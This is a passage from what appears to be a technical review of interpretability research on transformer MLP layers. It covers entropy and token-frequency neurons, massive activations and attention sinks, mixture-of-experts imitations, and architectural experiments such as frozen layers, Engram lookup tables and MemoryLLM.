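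Balogh then trained a simple classifier to predict from the layer's input whether the linear map would suffice. If the layer divided tokens cleanly into two groups, the classifier should have been able to separate them. It scored only 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and larger classifiers did no better. Balogh also divided the inputs into 20 clusters and found none where the linear map consistently sufficed or consistently failed.

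Token identity didn't reliably predict whether the MLP was needed either. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also occurred in another set, only 47 still qualified. An early result suggested that the classifier separated function words from content words, but this didn't hold on new text. Balogh concludes that associating a direction with a linguistic category can produce a persuasive explanation that fails on a different corpus. The same caution applies to the labels of the neurons in GPT-2 Small.

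However, the low scores partly reflect how Balogh defined the task. The classifier had to separate positions above the median change in loss from those below it. In layer 12, the median change was only 0.003, so for many positions the right answer was close to arbitrary. For the most sensitive 5% of positions, the change was at least 0.45. Training a classifier to find those positions would be a fairer test of whether the layer treats exceptional tokens differently.

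The classifier did save computation. In GPT-2 Medium it sent about 40% of positions to the linear map, which usually raised perplexity by less than 1%. But in a layer where using the linear map at every position raises perplexity by only 1.6%, using it at a random 40% of positions would raise perplexity by about 0.6%. A small increase is therefore mainly evidence that the layer is nearly linear for most tokens, and only secondarily that the classifier chose well.

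### Do knowledge neurons route?

*Darkness Visible* also reinterprets Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons. It tested their method on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-ranked neurons for a prompt were among the 27 that the preprint assigns to its routing program. Setting the top 20 to zero made the correct answer more likely on 17 of the prompts and raised its probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that removing them lets through factual information from attention.

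The size and consistency of the rise make it unlikely that the neurons store the answers. But the result is odd, because setting a single neuron with a high positive score in Dai and colleagues' formula to zero should make the answer less likely. The rise could come from interactions among the 20 neurons, or from ranking them by the absolute value of their scores. If they were ranked that way, some of them would have made the answer less likely from the start, and the experiment would not be testing the neurons that Dai and colleagues meant.

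In a second test, *Darkness Visible* looked for facts in the neurons outside the routing program by adding up their contributions on 160 factual prompts, starting with the largest. The correct answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible answers, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second". It reached the top ten for none of the 15 prompts about capitals, so the last MLP layer evidently does not supply the names of capitals by itself.

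Studies of recall place the enrichment of the subject in earlier layers. *Darkness Visible* accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct attributes, and restricts its claim about knowledge neurons to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. It also suggests that ROME changes routing decisions instead of stored facts, but this goes beyond its evidence because Meng and colleagues edited middle layers.

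### Specialist neurons in a synthetic task

Rahman and colleagues report stronger causal evidence, though from a much simpler setting. They trained transformers on a synthetic task in which the input determines which operation the model must perform. The models could not learn this input-dependent behaviour with attention alone and needed a nonlinear MLP layer. In that layer, they found separate groups of neurons for different operations, such as adding numbers (SUM) and finding the largest (MAX).

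Ablating either group of neurons damaged that group's own operation and spared the other, a result called a double dissociation. This is good evidence that the neurons are specialized, because if the SUM neurons did general work that every calculation needs, removing them would probably have damaged both operations.

Rahman and colleagues also describe generalist neurons that route information to the specialists. The double dissociation doesn't test this claim, because each specialist could respond to the instruction directly. Generalists also couldn't route information to specialists in the same layer, since all the neurons in a layer process the input in parallel. A suitable test would replace the generalists' activations on a SUM problem with those from a MAX problem and check whether the model then performs MAX, using specialists in a later layer. The researchers also found sparse activity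 and neurons specialised for nouns and verbs in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, which extends the evidence for specialisation to ordinary language.

### Explicit routers and hidden experts

Some language models do have a router in the full sense. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller MLPs, called experts, take the place of one large MLP layer. As *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, the layer's output is

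$$y=\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n(x)\,E_n(x)$$

where $E_n(x)$ is the output of expert $n$ and $r_n(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The router is typically a single linear layer that scores every expert. It keeps the $k$ best, and the others do not run for that token. Because the router has its own weights, a researcher can change its choice without altering any expert. An ordinary dense layer has no such component, and all of its neurons compute their activations for every token.

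Neurons in a dense layer may still fall into groups that resemble experts. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "modularity" for neurons that activate together. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) tested neurons and groups of neurons for 576 narrow functions, including distinguishing true from false statements of a given relation. Such tests can reveal specialised groups, but these groups don't need a router, because each neuron's key can determine when it activates.

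In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) asked whether a mixture of experts can imitate a dense layer. He trained imitations of the middle MLP layer in Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, using about 4 million input vectors that the models produced on Wikipedia text. Some imitations were smaller dense layers. Others had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, with only a few active at a time, plus a small dense part that was always active.

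With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures reproduced the layer's output better than dense imitations did. In Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, some mixtures matched a dense imitation with eight times as many active neurons. The advantage almost vanished when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. The hidden structure therefore depends on the kind of inputs the layer normally receives.

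The dense part also improved the imitation. With 256 active neurons in an imitation of Pythia-70M, the unexplained variation was 3.0% when the router selected all of them and 2.3% when half were always active. Since each expert has a single neuron, the selectively active part closely resembles a transcoder and shares its weakness, which is that it can imitate the original layer well without using that layer's units. The larger mixtures had about 24 times as many experts as the Pythia-410M layer has neurons.

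Boix-Adsera's theory gives another reason not to infer routing from a good imitation. He proves that a sparse mixture can closely approximate any linear function if each input combines only a few vectors from a dictionary of nearly perpendicular ones. For example, if every input is one of 1,000 perpendicular vectors and the layer simply copies it, a mixture can do the same with 1,000 one-neuron experts, one active at a time, whereas a dense layer needs at least 1,000 active neurons. Copying treats every input the same way, so the mixture is using a router to imitate a function that does no routing.

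## Which neurons regulate the model's output rather than supply its content?

Some MLP neurons have large effects because they change how confident the model is, shift its predictions towards common or rare words, or write enormous values that attention layers later rely on. They don't supply facts, compute answers or determine how the model processes a token. Researchers described most of these neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 before 2025. Newer work has confirmed some of the findings in more recent models and corrected others.

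### Changing confidence without changing the answer

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the vocabulary, so high entropy means low confidence. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) gave the name "entropy neurons" to a few last-layer neurons whose activations strongly affect entropy. These neurons have unusually long value vectors that barely change the differences between tokens' logits. Since training penalises large weights, the vectors should have shrunk if they had no function.

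To work out what entropy neurons do, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*) split GPT-2 Small's residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the output embedding matrix amplifies each one. Amplification drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen directions, which they call an effective null space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

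What they write still makes the residual stream longer. The final normalisation scales the stream down in proportion to its length, which makes every logit smaller. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 in the null space. The total length rises from 3 to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its value:

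| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 5 | 87.6% | 3 | 74.0% |
| "nurse" | 3 | 11.9% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| "lawyer" | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.7% |

The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.30 if "doctor" is correct and falls from 2.13 to 1.50 if "nurse" is correct. The neuron therefore increases the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it by more when the model is confidently wrong. An entropy neuron can also raise confidence if its vector points against what is already in the null space, which reduces the norm of the residual stream.

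To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, which gives the total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation factor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect (DE). The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The direct and total effects hardly differed for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

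*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later described GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Their entropy neurons still wrote mainly into the null space, but ablating these neurons made almost no difference to the loss. Ablation still had a noticeable effect in control models given the same kind of fine-tuning but with normalisation kept. This is strong evidence that the neurons work by changing the normalisation scale.

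*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons changed whether models answered from the prompt or from what they had learned in training, and did so more often than ablating random neurons. Rescaling alone can't change which token ranks first, so if the models always chose their top token, some of this effect must have come from what the neurons write outside the null space. The null space may also have some direct effect on the output, since *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that the directions the output matrix amplifies least matter more than their size suggests.

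### Hedging on repeated text

One of the six neurons, N2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages, which made the model very confident during the second copy. When they stopped N2378's activation from rising above its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. On repeated phrases in ordinary web text, the drop was at most 20%.

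The signal comes at least partly from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Forcing one such head to attend to the first token instead lowered N2378's activation considerably, and disabling two more as well lowered it further. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of uncertainty in models that answer from retrieved documents, points out that these tests used only exact repetition. It is unclear whether the same connection operates when a model has to reconcile a document with what it already knows.

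### Favouring common or rare tokens

When a model has little to go on, a reasonable guess is to predict each token according to how often it occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move predictions towards or away from this distribution, and called them token-frequency neurons. If $f_t$ is a token's frequency in the training text, the direction they write along in the logits is

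$$v_t=\log f_t-\text{mean}(\log f)$$

Adding $\lambda v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_t^{\lambda}$, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases tenfold. A token-frequency neuron can therefore change the top prediction, unlike an entropy neuron.

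The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron, then adjusted the logits so that their component along $v$ kept its original value. If this removes most of the ablation's effect on the loss, the neuron affects the loss mainly through token frequency. For the clearest examples in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the adjustment removed around 60% of the effect.

When one such neuron in Pythia-410M becomes more active, the model's predictions move closer to the frequency distribution, even though the neuron's value vector suppresses common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so making them less likely brings the predictions closer to their true frequencies. The evidence for these neurons comes from small models released in 2023 or earlier.

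### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron has a useful general function, we might expect it to appear whenever a similar model is trained. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They subtracted a baseline, the best correlation achieved by random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four other models.

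Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold, which the paper describes as arbitrary. In GPT-2 Small, 4.16% did. Universal neurons tended to have large weights and to be usually inactive but occasionally very active, as you would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Some respond to single letters, others to a comma in the previous token or to medical text.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also classified neurons by their output weights. Many neurons in late layers promote a coherent set of tokens, and others, usually in even later layers, suppress such a set. One suppression neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Balogh also classified some neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer as suppressing tokens. Many of the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, seemed to suppress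 tokens too.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly raised the loss, so the models do use them. But both studies compared models with the same architecture and training data, which makes matches easiest to find. We can't infer from these results how many neurons in a current Llama model have counterparts in a Qwen model.

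### Cancellation without rejection

Patrawala and colleagues interpreted the partial cancellation between neighbouring layers as later layers rejecting unsuitable features proposed by earlier ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested that interpretation by removing the previous layer's contribution $v$ from the next MLP layer's input. They could then split what the next layer writes along $v$ into three parts:

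$$\text{output along }v=A+C-D$$

$A$ is what attention writes, $C$ is what the MLP layer writes even when $v$ is absent, and $D$, the damping, is how much less it writes because $v$ is present. The layers cancel when $D$ is larger than $A+C$.

Most of the MLP layer's damping applies to any input to the layer. If the layer were rejecting particular features, it should damp the previous layer's contribution more than other vectors, but in all ten gated models it damped the previous layer's contribution at a different token more. Comparisons with random directions were less uniform, and on one measure the MLP layer damped the previous layer's contribution up to 44% more than random directions.

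The damping comes mainly from neurons whose gates are closed. In the "review" example from the previous section, a neuron with a gate reading of −1 subtracted 0.27 times the direction it would have added with its gate open. One such neuron has little influence, but 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons strengthen a direction when their gates are open. Together, the closed neurons subtract 15% to 46% of an average direction, although the effect varies widely between directions and the layer amplifies some of them.

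An experiment by Dam and Gopalakrishnan supports this explanation. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with an unchanged gate. The modified model's loss was 0.165 higher, or about 18% more perplexity, so the trained model had come to depend on the negative part. Small models trained without it from the start showed no clear disadvantage.

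### How a few neurons write massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

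Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where they begin and end. MLP layers near the start of the model write them, and layers near the end add values of the opposite sign that cancel them:

| Model | Layers | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP layer 2 | MLP layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLP layers 4 and 5 | MLP layer 27, attention layer 28 |
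| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP layer 7 | MLP layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP layer 7 | Attention layer 40 |

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the source down to between one and three neurons in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A single entry of the MLP layer's input triggers them. In Llama 3.2 1B, this entry was about 8.8 for the first token of one test sequence, while every other entry was below 2 in size. If one entry $x$ dominates the input and neuron $j$ reads it with weights $g_j$ and $u_j$, then

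$$a_j\approx(g_jx)(u_jx)=g_ju_j\,x^2\quad\text{when }g_jx>0$$

and close to zero otherwise. Doubling $x$ roughly quadruples the activation. One neuron in the second layer has by far the largest combination of weights for this entry, and its value vector has the same few extreme entries as the massive activation. Mao and colleagues also gave the layer random input vectors. It produced massive activations when they put the largest number in the triggering entry, but not when they put it in either of two other entries.

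They dispute part of the earlier explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which assumes that the gate's nonlinearity leaves the readings almost unchanged. Across all the neurons in the layer, this was approximately true in only one of the six models. However, only a few neurons write the massive activation, and the assumption could still hold for those. In both explanations, a few neurons with unusually large weights multiply two readings of the same signal.

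### Massive activations and the first token

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons that effectively switch attention heads off by directing their attention to the first token. Many heads give this token most of their attention, which makes it an attention sink, and a head can use the sink when it has nothing useful to copy. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers process it in much the same way in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations in first position. Normalisation then makes the first token's vector nearly the same whatever the word is.

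Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when massive activations are missing or constant, by changing them in the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations | Perplexity, Llama 2 7B | Perplexity, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 5,729 |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 4.88 |

The models depend on these massive activations but not on any variation in them, so the activations work like a fixed bias and carry almost no information about the text. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero did little or no harm in several models, including Falcon-2-11B. The paper found no clear way to predict which models would be harmed.

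*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing the MLP's contribution to the first token at the layer where massive activations arise also prevented attention sinks at every depth. Mao and colleagues intervened more narrowly, changing only the triggering entry in Llama 3.2 1B. The first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 only when they set the entry to −7.5 or lower. At zero, it stayed at about 0.89. A strongly negative value can therefore weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't depend on the entry's usual high value.

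Training models differently separates the two phenomena. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

| Design | Perplexity | Attention-sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
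| Attention layers in place of MLP layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Existing models may use massive activations to create attention sinks, but a model can learn to create attention sinks in other ways. The last row shows that large activations can develop without MLP layers, though they build up gradually over several layers and stay smaller.

### Why vocabulary projection misreads these neurons

Projecting a neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary is informative only if the neuron matters because of the tokens that vector favours. For an entropy neuron, the projection ranks tokens by differences too small to matter and misses the neuron's effect on the scale of the logits. For a suppression neuron with positive activations, the informative tokens are at the bottom of the list. A gated neuron can promote or suppress the tokens at the top of its list, depending on the sign of its activation.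 A neuron that writes massive activations affects predictions mainly through attention, and later layers cancel most of what it writes before it reaches the output.

N2123, the neuron that Balogh called an exception handler, is also one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. *Darkness Visible* reports that its value vector closely resembles the average value vector of the consensus neurons, which suggested that they promote similar words. But the vectors could also be similar because both have a large component in the null space, which hardly affects any word's score. Comparing the vectors without that component would show whether the neurons promote similar words.

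Causal methods can miss regulating neurons too. Rushing and Nanda recommended holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation to avoid misleading results, but this removes most of an entropy neuron's effect. RelP and attribution graphs also treat the factor as constant, so they underestimate the effect of these neurons. Replacing a massive activation with its average makes it look irrelevant, while setting it to zero can destroy the model's predictions. The always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside in Llama 3.1 8B would be good candidates for tests that vary both the normalisation and the replacement value.

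## Could another part of the model do the same work?

Ablation and patching measure which parts a finished model depends on. They can't show that a function had to be in the MLP layers, because attention might have learned it if the architecture had been slightly different. To find out, researchers change the architecture before training. They freeze one kind of layer, redesign it or give the model a separate memory, then check which abilities get worse and which parts of the model take over the function.

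### An attention head can imitate a neuron

In principle, attention could do everything that a plain MLP layer does. In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris (2023) prove that one attention head can exactly reproduce one neuron whose nonlinearity is SiLU (also called Swish) or a close approximation of GELU or ReLU.

An attention head scores the positions it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies a weighted average of what it reads there. Huben and Morris add an artificial "bias token" to the text and let each position attend only to itself and to that token. To imitate a neuron with key $k$ and value $v$, the head gives the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-k\cdot x$. The weight on the position itself is then

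$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^{-k\cdot x}}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(k\cdot x)$$

The head copies $(k\cdot x)\,v$ from the position and nothing from the bias token, so its output is $\mathrm{SiLU}(k\cdot x)\,v$, the same as the neuron's. If $k\cdot x$ is 2, for example, the position gets a weight of 0.88 and the head writes 1.76 times the value vector. If $k\cdot x$ is −2, the weight is 0.12 and the head writes −0.24 times the value vector.

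Building an MLP layer this way takes a very large number of attention heads. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96, and replacing its MLP layer would take another 49,152. The new heads also never copy anything from one word to another, which is what attention is normally for. The proof shows that attention can represent what a plain MLP layer computes, but not that training would produce such a solution. Huben and Morris leave open whether attention-only models could match models with MLP layers in practice. They might come fairly close, since perplexity rose only slightly when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of MLP layers.

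### Freezing one part before training

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models in which some weights kept their random starting values. A frozen layer still transforms its input, but it can't learn anything. They compared a standard model with three variants:

- **Frozen MLP.** All the weights in the MLP layers stay random.
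- **Frozen queries and keys.** The weights that determine attention scores stay random, but the scores still depend on the input.
- **Fixed mixing.** Random numbers replace the attention scores, so each position always combines the others in the same proportions, whatever the text.

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and has to give the second. The multi-hop task chains several such lookups. In the memorisation task, the model has to learn 262,144 associations, each with one of 512 possible answers. The associations are random, so the model can't infer one from the others.

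| Task | Standard | Frozen MLP | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Multi-hop lookup, accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Memorisation, accuracy | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Memorisation, bits per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity | 2.78 | | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Freezing the MLP layers barely affected retrieval from the prompt but greatly reduced memorisation. The frozen-MLP model had half as many trainable parameters as the standard one, but it also stored less than half as much per parameter. The true gap may be larger, because the standard model learned every association and might have had room for more.

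Learned attention also contributes to memorisation. Freezing the queries and keys cut the number of trainable parameters by only about 8%, but accuracy fell to 69%. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are mainly responsible for memorisation and that attention works together with them.

This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers stored as much per parameter as ordinary ones, given enough exposures. The results may differ because a frozen layer keeps adding the output of random weights to the residual stream, and the rest of the model has to compensate for it. The two experiments also used different data and training schedules.

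The results also suggest that MLP layers can do more than memorise. The model with fixed mixing learned to add ten-digit numbers and scored 100% on sums that were not in its training data, while the standard model scored 98.6%. Its attention scores ignored the input, so the trained MLP layers probably did much of the calculation. The addition comparison leaves out the frozen-MLP model, so we can't tell whether trained attention could also have learned the task.

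Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation for why the layers specialise. They studied a synthetic task in which the next token depends partly on general associations and partly on the context. The feed-forward layers tended to learn simple associations such as bigrams (pairs of tokens that often occur together), while the attention layers learned to reason from the context. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that a key factor is noise in the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. If this is right, the specialisation depends on the training process as well as on what each layer can represent. They also found similar differences when they ablated parts of pretrained Pythia models on simple reasoning tasks.

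### How the design of the MLP layer affects attention

A smaller change than freezing a layer can also move work to attention. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers with four kinds of MLP layer: plain dense, gated, mixture-of-experts, and mixture-of-experts with gated experts. All four had nearly the same total number of parameters. The mixture-of-experts layers split their parameters among four experts and used only one expert per token, so each token could use only about a quarter of the neurons.

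The models learned three tasks. One was to add 7 to a three-digit number, writing the ones digit first and carrying where necessary. Another was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The third was to count how often each token occurred in a sequence of ten. Smithline and Mascioli then set the output of the MLP layer or the attention layer to zero. The table shows the accuracy that remained, averaged over five training runs:

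| MLP design | Adding 7, no MLP | Adding 7, no attention | Modular addition, no MLP | Counting, no MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% | 32.3% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Gated | 9.7% | 30.7% | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Mixture of experts | 44.3% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Gated mixture of experts | 41.7% | 21.8% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

The dense and mixture-of-experts models both scored 100% on adding 7 when intact, so their outputs alone would not distinguish them. When the MLP layer was removed, the dense model's digit accuracy fell to about chance, while the mixture-of-experts model still got 44% of digits right. Attention had evidently taken over part of the calculation in the mixture-of-experts model. Consistent with this, attention supplied about 60% of the correct digit's logit in the intact mixture-of-experts model, compared with about 40% in the intact dense model.

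Further experiments on adding 7 help explain the shift:

| Model | Accuracy without the MLP |
|---|---|
| Dense layer | 11.9% |
| Dense layer as narrow as one expert | 23.7% |
| Mixture of experts, one expert per token | 44.3% |
| The same mixture with a frozen random router | 49.1% |
| The same mixture with two experts per token | 18.7% |

Having fewer neurons available for each token accounts for about 12 points of the difference between the dense layer and the mixture. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the other 21 or so to dividing the tokens among experts. The shift occurred even without learned routing. But the standard deviation between training runs was 12.5 points for the ordinary mixture, so five runs could easily miss a moderate effect of learned routing.

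The work moved even though the experts could do it. When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention and trained the rest of the model, the mixture-of-experts layer learned to add 7 perfectly. In counting, too, what a part can learn differs from what it does in a normally trained model. A model could learn to count with either attention or the MLP layer frozen, but models trained in the usual way failed when the MLP output was removed.

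Gating changed how the MLP layer represented the calculation, but it did not shift work to attention. In modular addition, Smithline and Mascioli measured how much of each neuron's response followed a single period. The average was 0.34 for dense layers and 0.17 for gated ones. They then looked at the directions in which the activations varied most, which combine many neurons. Along the strongest of these, the value was 0.41 for dense layers and 0.49 for gated ones. The gated layers kept the periodic structure but spread it over groups of neurons. This doesn't happen in every gated model, since Feucht and colleagues found individual neurons with clear periods in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, a search of single neurons could miss a calculation in one design that it would find in another.

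### A lookup table for common phrases

If MLP layers spend much of their capacity recognising familiar phrases, giving the model a separate store for phrases should free that capacity for other uses. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, tested this at a much larger scale in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They added a module called Engram to a 30-layer mixture-of-experts model.

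At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a phrase into a row number, selects a learned vector from a table. Different phrases can land on the same row, so the module uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and joins the resulting vectors into one vector $e$. It then compares $e$ with the current residual stream vector $h$ to decide how much to add:

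$$\text{output}=\alpha\,W_V e,\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot \bar k}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad k=W_K e$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$ are learned, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the bars indicate normalisation. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the module adds almost nothing. The module ends with a short convolution, which combines the results at nearby positions. Engram operates at layers 2 and 15.

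For a fair comparison, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The model with Engram scored higher on every benchmark they reported, including these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mixture of experts | With Engram | Gain |
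|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions in Chinese | 57.9 | 61.9 | 4.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Difficult science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
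| MATH | Mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

The factual questions improved least of the benchmarks listed here, which suggests that the table's main benefit isn't room for more facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the early layers no longer have to rebuild common phrases from their parts, which leaves more layers for reasoning. They cite an earlier study of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a model's vector at "Wales" first represented a country, then a royal title, and only by layer 6 the person. A table lookup could supply a representation of the person almost immediately.

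Two measurements are consistent with this explanation. The model with Engram approached its final predictions in earlier layers, and its vectors at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. In a smaller model, the module also worked best at layer 2 and became less useful in later layers. But the layer comparison used the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, and similar vectors don't show that the later layers do more reasoning. Ablating the early experts in both models would be a more direct test. If the table has taken over phrase recognition, removing those experts should damage phrase recognition less in the model with Engram.

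The table may reduce the work of attention as well as that of experts. Cheng and colleagues took versions of the two models that predicted text equally well and trained both further on long texts. The model with Engram then found several pieces of information hidden in a long document with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the model without it. The researchers infer that attention had less work to do on nearby words and so could handle distant ones better.

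Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the trained model, which then kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a reading comprehension test. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge. However, the table could instead just identify people and places, a step the experts depend on to supply the facts about them. The model trained without a table scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the intact model, so experts can evidently learn to support the same answers. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the model was not trained to run with the table switched off.

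A table can't replace the experts entirely. Smaller models with a fixed parameter budget performed best when the table had 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token. Performance declined when the table's share grew much larger.

### MLP layers that read only the current token

Engram adds a table beside the MLP layers. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, instead turned the MLP layers themselves into one. In their design, every MLP layer reads the original embedding $x_0$ of the current token, while attention still reads the residual stream $x_L$:

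$$x_{L+1}=x_L+\mathrm{Attn}_L(x_L)+\mathrm{MLP}_L(x_0)$$

The MLP output at "Jordan" is therefore the same after "Michael" as after "the river". After training, one can compute and store each layer's MLP output for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The neuron in Sanderson's lesson that detects both "Michael" and "Jordan" could not exist in such a model, so attention would have to combine the two names.

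Jaiswal and colleagues compared these models with standard ones after training on 50 billion tokens. Active parameters are those the model still needs once the stored outputs have replaced its MLP layers:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
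| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At equal total size, using MLP layers that received no context raised perplexity by 12% on web text and 18% on Wikipedia. The larger MemoryLLM did worse than a standard model with far fewer parameters. But the smaller MemoryLLM did better than a standard model with about as many active parameters, so the fixed outputs were useful.

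Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a variant called Flex-MemoryLLM, which moves three-eighths of each MLP layer's parameters to a separate module that reads the residual stream. At a total size of about 1.2 billion parameters, it nearly matched the standard model. The new module is linear, so only attention and normalisation process the context nonlinearly in this design. A model can apparently do almost as well without the nonlinear processing of context that standard MLP layers provide.

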